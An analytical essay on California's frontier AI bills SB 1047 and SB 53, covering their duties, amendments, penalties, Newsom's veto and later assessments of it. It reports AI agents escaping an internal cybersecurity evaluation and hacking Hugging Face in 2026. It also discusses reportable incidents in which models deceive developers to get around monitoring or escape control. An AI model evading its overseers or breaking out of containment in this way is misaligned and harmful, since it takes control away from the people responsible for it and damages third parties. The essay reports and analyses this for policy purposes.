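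If someone removed the refusals and used the model to make a virus that killed people, the attorney general could recover a civil penalty for the deaths only by showing that the company's violation caused them. The company could reply that the test would have found nothing, or that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. If nobody had been hurt, the attorney general could generally obtain only a court order, such as one requiring the company to run the test.

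### Penalties and court orders

The maximum civil penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for each later one. That cost would have been calculated at average cloud prices, excluding salaries and data. If the computing power cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The attorney general could have sought this civil penalty only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm. A developer would not have faced this penalty just for publishing its protocol late.

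A $10 million fine is small compared with a disaster that causes $500 million of damage. The larger financial threat came from monetary and punitive damages, which the attorney general could also have sought. The bill did not cap monetary damages. It left other laws in place, so victims could still have brought their own negligence claims. Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability under the bill to customers.

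Courts could have granted an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called this power "a vector for overreach" because it covered the entire bill. Calvin had already pointed out, in his overview of the amendments, that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. An injunction would therefore have been hard to get over missing paperwork, but easier to get against the imminent release of a model that could help make a pathogen, when it would have been most useful.

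### Employees, computing clusters and the state board

Much of the evidence about a developer's conduct would have been inside the company. SB 1047 would therefore have barred developers and their contractors from preventing workers' reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing workers for making them. A worker would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of unreasonable risk would have been protected even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover. The bill would also have protected contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

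Developers would also have had to provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints. A worker who used it would have received monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and officers not implicated in the complaints would have seen them at least quarterly.

The bill gave separate duties to operators of large computing clusters, which it defined by the same speed and network thresholds as Executive Order 14110. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. Operators also had to keep their records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's computing promptly. The bill set penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations.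 Anthropic thought these rules duplicated federal ones, but the cloud rules that Biden's order had called for concerned only foreign customers.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the state's work under the bill. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics. The bill would have barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

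The Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds, written binding rules for auditors and issued safety guidance every year, all with the board's approval. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, but it would not have been binding. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, if the legislature later funded it.

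### What the August amendments changed

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August, two weeks before the final votes. The table compares the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with the enrolled bill.

| Subject | Text of 3 July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | A protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
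| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Civil penalties | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or pose an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or during an imminent threat; could order shutdown or deletion of the model | No such condition; shutdown and deletion not named |
| State regulator | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | The existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board |
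| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |
| Tests | Specific tests and passing results named before training | A testing procedure before training; a record of the tests before use or release |
| Access to the protocol | A copy to the Frontier Model Division | Publication with redactions; full text to the attorney general on request |
| Audits | From 2028 | From 2026, under binding state rules |
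| Prices | Uniform public price lists for models and computing clusters | Removed |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the legal standard's focus from the result to the developer's conduct. The July text required a developer to show in advance, though not with certainty, that its protocol would keep dangerous models from being built. Such an assurance is hard to give because, as Calvin explained, models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care also had the advantage of being familiar to courts.

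Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In its July letter, it argued that AI safety was too young a field for officials to judge protocols before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had spent months writing its own framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. It wanted the state to punish companies for lying about their protocols or failing to publish or follow them, but to let the companies decide what the protocols contained. If a catastrophe occurred, courts would consider whether a poor protocol had contributed to it. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* repeated a TechCrunch report that many of the amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions.

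Other objections influenced the final text. Opponents had worried about the cost of a new agency, so Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division. Open-source developers gained the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Companies had complained about the price lists, which had little to do with catastrophes.

Wiener did not accept all of Anthropic's proposals. The bill still required incident reports within 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days so that staff could deal with the emergency first. It also kept the rules for cloud customers and the minimum contents of the protocol. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

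The amendments weakened the state's power to fine a developer before anyone was hurt, but they kept the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. The July ban covered only commercial or public use, and the enrolled bill extended it to use inside the company. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

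## Why did Governor Newsom veto SB 1047, and were his reasons good?

Both houses had passed SB 1047 by wide margins. The Senate approved an early version 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024 and the final text 30 to 9 after the Assembly's August vote, according to the Council of Europe's European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required two thirds of each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

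### The argument in the veto message

In his letter to the Senate, Newsom (2024) conceded much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols, and he wanted severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve, or that a state had no role in national security risks. He objected to the bill's method, on four grounds:

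1. SB 1047 selects models by their size and cost instead of their actual risk.
2. Smaller, specialised models may prove equally dangerous or more so, and a law that leaves them out could give the public "a false sense of security".
3. The bill ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, so it imposes strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model.
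4. Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and SB 1047 does not.

### Size, cost and smaller models

Newsom was right that size and cost are poor measures of danger, and the expert study he later commissioned reached the same conclusion. SB 1047 also lacked the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models, so a model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have been above the order's threshold but not covered by the bill.

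But Newsom presented a choice between regulating by computing power and regulating by actual risk, and SB 1047 used both. Computing power and cost determined which developers had to test their models. Permission to release a model then depended on the risk it posed. The developer of a large but harmless model would have had to pay for tests, a protocol and audits, but could then have released it.

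A law that misses some dangerous models can still be better than no law. The false sense of security would have outweighed the benefit only if regulating large models had made people much less careful about small ones, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would. The gap for biological models was a reason to add a lower threshold for them, which the legislature could have done the following year.

Supporters of the bill doubted that Newsom meant this objection. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger TheZvi argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered smaller models. He noted that Newsom had worried, weeks before the veto, about the bill's "chilling effect" on small developers. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers low for start-ups.

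### Where a model is used

Newsom's third ground fits many of the harms AI already causes. A small model that helps run an electrical grid or sort medical records can do more damage than a large one that answers questions about parcel deliveries. If the worry is a wrong diagnosis or a biased hiring decision, it makes sense to regulate the hospital or the employer.

It fits the harms SB 1047 targeted much less well. A general-purpose model that handles customer service may also be able to help with a pathogen, and a terrorist would not report that use to a regulator. TheZvi argued that once a developer has released a dangerous model, especially by publishing its weights, nobody can enforce limits on its use. Only the developer can reliably act before release.

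The bill also did not set standards for individual functions. Its duties fell on the developer, however the model was later used, so a shop that used a covered model to answer its customers would have had none.

The case for regulating uses of AI is serious, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks for it and why, and a developer often can't tell which. But use-based rules may cost businesses more, because they reach every company that deploys AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom TheZvi quoted with approval, warned of this after the veto, citing a California rule that already required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI.

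### Evidence before rules

Newsom wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means studying how quickly dangerous capabilities are growing and basing the rules on the findings. He pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, and to studies he had ordered in 2023 of threats to California's critical infrastructure.

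The evidence in 2024 was thin. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that developers lacked the standardised tests they would need to confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Anthropic had more direct evidence from its work with biodefence and cyber experts, and saw a trend toward serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. This forecast came from a company with an interest in how the law turned out, though it did not make the company's product look good.

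Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the House Democrats in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi argued that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that the leading companies had already promised the White House to run such tests. A year later, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the same dilemma: early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

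SB 1047 would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, by requiring developers to test their models and record the results. Without such a law, officials depended on what companies agreed to share.

This reply works for the duties to test and publish, but less well for the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, because a court would have had to use the same immature tests to decide whether a model was unreasonably dangerous. Newsom's fourth ground is therefore a fair argument for starting with disclosure, but a weak one for having no law in the meantime.

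### Who stood where

Most of the large developers that took a public position opposed the bill. Meta wrote to Wiener in June 2024, before the August amendments, that he was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, as Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported. More than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could destroy the state's technology industry.

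OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after he announced the amendments. The company supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but opposed the bill because it wanted the federal government to regulate such models.

Anthropic, which had obtained many of the August amendments, explained its cautious approval to Newsom the same day. It listed three benefits: companies would have to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, liability would depend partly on how good those protocols were, and developers would have more reason to invest in safety research. It did not ask Newsom to sign. It also partly blamed the bill's backers for the opposition, because they had been slow to see how much harm burdensome side provisions could do.

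In an unusual step, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed the bill separately. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved it and said they would support its whistleblower protections and public computing cluster, but they still wanted the Assembly to reject it.

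Researchers also disagreed about the bill. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, urged Newsom to sign it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had publicly opposed it that summer, and Newsom named her as an adviser on AI rules when he announced the veto. She said in a statement reported by Courthouse News that governing AI well would depend on scientific evidence.

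### Objections that Newsom did not rely on

Much of the summer's debate concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Lofgren argued that developers would stop publishing weights if the law held them liable for how other people used the models, and that this would hurt start-ups that could not afford to train their own. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software and models, also asked Wiener for changes to protect open-source developers. Lofgren could cite a federal report from July 2024, in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

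Gandhi answered that the bill already limited the shutdown duty and moved responsibility to anyone who spent heavily on fine-tuning a model. Wiener told critics that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both were right about the text, but if a developer published a model that could help make a pathogen, users could have cheaply removed most of the protections the developer could add, so reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private.

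SB 1047 would therefore have discouraged some open releases, and for dangerous models that was part of its purpose. If the federal report was right about the models of 2024, they posed no unreasonable risk and developers could have kept publishing them, though developers would still have had to pay for the tests and accept some legal uncertainty.

A related complaint was that developers would be held responsible for other people's crimes. The eight House members called it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do (quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) claimed that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". A coalition letter published by the technology trade group NetChoice (2024) objected that the bill regulated developing models instead of misusing them.

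The final bill required reasonable care, not complete control. The Chamber's objection to the ban on dangerous releases was stronger, because the ban mentioned neither care nor knowledge, but a few more words could have fixed that. NetChoice's alternative, punishing misuse, does little to stop an attacker who expects to die or who lives beyond the reach of US courts, and it leaves no one obvious to punish when a model causes harm that nobody intended.

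Lofgren also thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms that people already suffered, such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. California also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the month before the veto.

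Lofgren and Eshoo suggested controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons of mass destruction. Those controls would help against a pathogen whether or not its maker had used AI, but not against a cyberattack.

OpenAI's main objection was that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Its argument about expertise had merit, since federal agencies know far more about biological and nuclear weapons than California's attorney general does. It also feared that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. Anthropic replied that California could draw on federal expertise by using the AI Safety Institute's guidance, and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law by passing its own.

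Later events supported that reply. In its letter, OpenAI had cited Executive Order 14110 as evidence of federal progress, but Trump revoked the order five months later. OpenAI also cited three bills in Congress, which it described as dealing with the AI Safety Institute's legal standing, access to AI resources and education. None of them would have imposed safety duties on OpenAI.

### A broader argument and a narrower law

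If smaller models can be just as dangerous and the setting matters more than the size, the obvious remedy is a law that covers more developers and adds duties for businesses that use AI. Newsom instead signed SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test for some duties. It treats a model in a hospital the same as one on a help desk. It is broader than SB 1047 in that it has no $100 million cost test, but its duties are much lighter.

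TheZvi concluded that Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext. He suggested that Newsom feared for the industry, gave in to its lobbying or was thinking of a presidential campaign. Companies certainly lobbied hard, but we can't tell from their letters why Newsom vetoed the bill. Newsom did mention possible harm to innovation in his veto message, though only in passing.

Of Newsom's reasons for the veto, his demand for evidence best matches what he did next. On the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to look more widely at AI threats to infrastructure and at possible mass casualties. He then asked experts for advice and signed a law that mainly requires disclosure. These actions are consistent with a belief that the danger was real but that too little was known to set a safety standard.

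### The verdicts of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, one of the organisations that had written to Wiener about open models. In September Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked people on both sides of the debate over the bill whether the veto had been a mistake.

Wiener said critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and turned out to be wrong. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who explained the August amendments and now works for Encode AI, said California could already have been setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead.

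Wiener also believed that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement, since the agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed. But OpenAI could have disputed that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which the bill required for a report. By contrast, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

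It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on unreasonably dangerous use did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. The state would have had to argue that the test was unreasonable, or rely on the duties that applied before training, such as cybersecurity and a working way to shut the model down. An auditor might have noticed the weak containment beforehand.

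Newsom's office did not defend his 2024 reasons for the veto. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the question left out SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The state can review SB 53's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them. By then, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were publicly asking for a stronger SB 53.

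Most of the House members who had asked for the veto declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation. He proposed a federal institute, which Congress has not created, with power over reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blamed for the hack.

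## What does SB 53 require, and what was removed to get it passed?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to advise the state on governing frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. The Senate had already passed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, by 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July Wiener expanded the bill to carry out the report's recommendations, and in early September he cut back many of the new duties. The Assembly passed the result 45 to 7 on 12 September.

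### What the California Report recommended

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report under the three advisers, took no position on any bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on that knowledge, but someone independent should be able to check their claims.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 did not rest on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that evidence should guide policy, but they defined it more broadly. In medicine, policymakers can often wait for a randomised trial. The science of testing AI models is too immature for that, and some of the possible harms are irreversible, so a legislature that waits to observe them may act too late. The report therefore also relies on simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. It recommends "evidence-generating policy",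 meaning rules that produce information for later decisions, such as a duty to publish test results.

In two of the historical cases, tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and energy companies' own simulations predicted lasting harm long before governments acted. These cases are good support for making companies disclose what they find, but weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, because smoking was already killing people when tobacco companies concealed the research.

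The report could quote the developers on the danger. Google had written that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces both passages.

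The report's main recommendations were:

- Developers should publish information about their models' risks, their safety practices and their tests before release, including why they consider a model safe enough.
- Independent outsiders should assess the risks too, with legal protection for researchers who do so.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to.
- Whistleblower protection should cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.
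- Officials should be able to update the thresholds that decide who is covered.

Bommasani and colleagues thought disclosure would be insufficient without outside assessment. A developer can disclose only what it knows, and they doubted that developers alone could understand a technology that was changing and spreading so fast. Outside assessors are more numerous, come from more varied backgrounds and can be free of commercial ties to the developer. Commenters on the draft replied that outside assessment was still an immature field, with no agreed standards and limited access to models.

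### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), enacted as Chapter 138 of that year's laws, defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small frontier developer owned by a very large company counts as large.

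| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year; publish material changes with reasons |
| Report on a new model | Basic facts, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Send summaries of assessments to the Office of Emergency Services |
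| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The same |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or its management | Also none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row weakens everything above it for smaller companies. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report a critical safety incident, but the attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53 for hiding one. Other laws still apply to the company, and an employee it punished for making a protected report could sue.

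Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
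- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This follows the report's advice to ask what risk a model adds beyond that of search engines and other older technologies. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

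SB 53 leaves a large gap in its coverage of cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them, with gang members directing each step. Because the model neither acts without human oversight nor evades its user's control, the law's wording does not require the developer's framework to address that risk, even if the attack does $2 billion of damage. The 8 July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it would have covered this case.

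### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
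- applying mitigations in light of those tests;
- reviewing the tests and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
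- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

SB 53 sets no standard for how well a developer must do any of this. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations. It must describe how it reviews them before a release, but it has to hold a model back only if its own framework requires it. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it created no duty to take that care.

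The duty to comply can still matter. Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before each release, an outside laboratory will test whether the new model can help users with pathogens, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The company has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. The attorney general needs to prove only that the company made the promise and skipped the test, which is much easier than proving that a release was unreasonably dangerous. But if the company wrote only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate", skipping the test probably doesn't break the law.

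A developer may also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. The law does not require advance notice. On a literal reading, a company could drop the outside test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that the company had to follow the published framework until it published another, but the text does not settle the point.

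### Public reports and confidential summaries

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report needs to include only the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it.

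A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved and what other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put this information in a system card, the document on testing and limitations that the biggest developers already publish with new models.

Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own work therefore does not have to publish a transparency report. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are confidential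 and exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 does not set how many assessments a developer must carry out, so a developer can have little to report because it has done few assessments.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand unredacted protocols. SB 53 has no such clause, so the attorney general would presumably have to use general investigative powers to obtain them.

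SB 53 supports these duties by banning any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer cannot avoid the second rule by staying silent, because SB 53 requires it to publish a framework.

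### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or "exfiltration" (copying out) of them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control" of a frontier model, if someone dies or is physically injured as a result;
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

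Only the last category can apply before anyone is harmed. If foreign spies copy the weights of a company's best model and nobody is hurt, the company does not have to tell the state. If someone uses the stolen copy to kill people two years later, the theft becomes reportable, but a warning is much less useful by then. The third category also excludes cases where a model escapes and wrecks another company's servers without injuring anyone. This limit became important after the Hugging Face attack in 2026.

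A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Oddly, this emergency rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and three of the four categories of incident require harm that has already happened. Read literally, the rule covers a model that has escaped its developer's control, injured one person and may injure more. It doesn't cover one that is about to injure its first victim, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. Other laws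 might require a warning in that case, and any sensible company would give one.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review what developers send, but does not have to review reports from the public. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual summary for the public, with much less detail and no company names.

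The July version sent incident reports to the attorney general. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for its work under the bill, at about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. The September version sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that office's costs at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year.

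The office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident rules, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. The federal document would not have to require reports to California. Developers could then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, and those that did would violate SB 53 if they broke it.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

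SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The list of recipients does not include journalists. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

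The rules of proof favour the employee. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher two weeks after she writes to the attorney general. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal channel much like the one in SB 1047.

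Only the attorney general can sue over breaches of the safety and disclosure duties, and only for a civil penalty against a large frontier developer. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The law does not explain when a continuing breach becomes several violations. Unlike SB 1047, it does not provide for court orders or damages against a developer that breaches these duties.

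### From the July text to the September text

The Assembly committee at first made the bill stricter. On 16 July Wiener agreed to amendments that added audits, a 24-hour emergency rule and fines of up to $10 million. The amendments also lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The final law kept the lower threshold and the 24-hour rule.

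Most of the other additions did not stay in the bill. After Wiener amended it again, the committee wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. The analysis attributed the narrowing to a wish "to address opposition concerns".

| Subject | Committee text of 16 July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
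| Models covered by the framework | Foundation models of any size, unless the developer justified an exclusion | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Stolen or altered weights | Reportable without any injury | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
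| Model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Whistleblower cover | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

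Almost every row shows a retreat, though the changes to the revenue threshold and the penalties were mixed. The July text regulated a single class of developer, those with revenue above $100 million. The September text reduced the duties of a company with $300 million in revenue from the full set to the basic ones. It also extended the basic duties to a company with $50 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold, which would have had no duties under the July text.

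The $10 million fine in the July text applied only to a developer's second or later knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The first such violation carried a maximum of $1 million. An accidental and harmless violation, such as publishing a document late, carried at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The enacted law removed this grace period and set a single maximum of $1 million for any violation. That is a tenth of the July maximum for the worst repeat violations and 100 times the maximum for a late document, though a court would still have to match the fine to the severity of the violation.

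The September text also strengthened developers' duty to follow their own plans. The July text required a developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan. The September text added the words "comply with" and an explicit penalty for breaking the plan.

Limiting the framework to models trained with more than 10^26 operations is harder to reconcile with Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which he rejected partly on the grounds that smaller models might be just as dangerous. The version of SB 53 he signed excludes a large company's smaller models, which the July version could have covered.

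### How the recommendations fared

The provisions on outside assessment were cut the most. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and concluded that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". Under the committee's amendments, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a developer had substantially complied with its plan, and identified any parts of the plan too unclear to judge compliance. Having auditors identify unclear parts would have given companies a reason to write precise plans, and nothing in the enacted law replaces that requirement.

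The final law still requires developers to describe how they use third parties and how far those parties took part in each assessment. A company could apparently comply by stating that they took no part. The shortage of qualified auditors was a fair objection to requiring audits at once, but a weaker reason to remove them altogether, because the July text had already delayed them until 2030. Neither version gave outside researchers the legal protection that the California Report had recommended.

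The enacted law still requires public disclosure, but developers no longer have to describe their practices "in specific detail". The July text required a large developer to explain why it had decided to release a model and what the limits of its assessments were. The developer also had to disclose how much access outside testers received and whether it had restricted what they could tell the public or the government. A coalition of the bill's supporters had traced the duty to explain a release, in subdivision (c)(3), to the report's advice on how developers justify their decisions. In the enacted law, (c)(3) instead lets a developer use its system card as its transparency report.

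SB 53 includes the report's combination of mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary reports from the public. But Bommasani and colleagues had recommended incident reporting as a way to learn from experience, and in other industries much of that experience comes from near misses. The legislature excluded most near misses by making most incidents reportable only if they cause death or injury.

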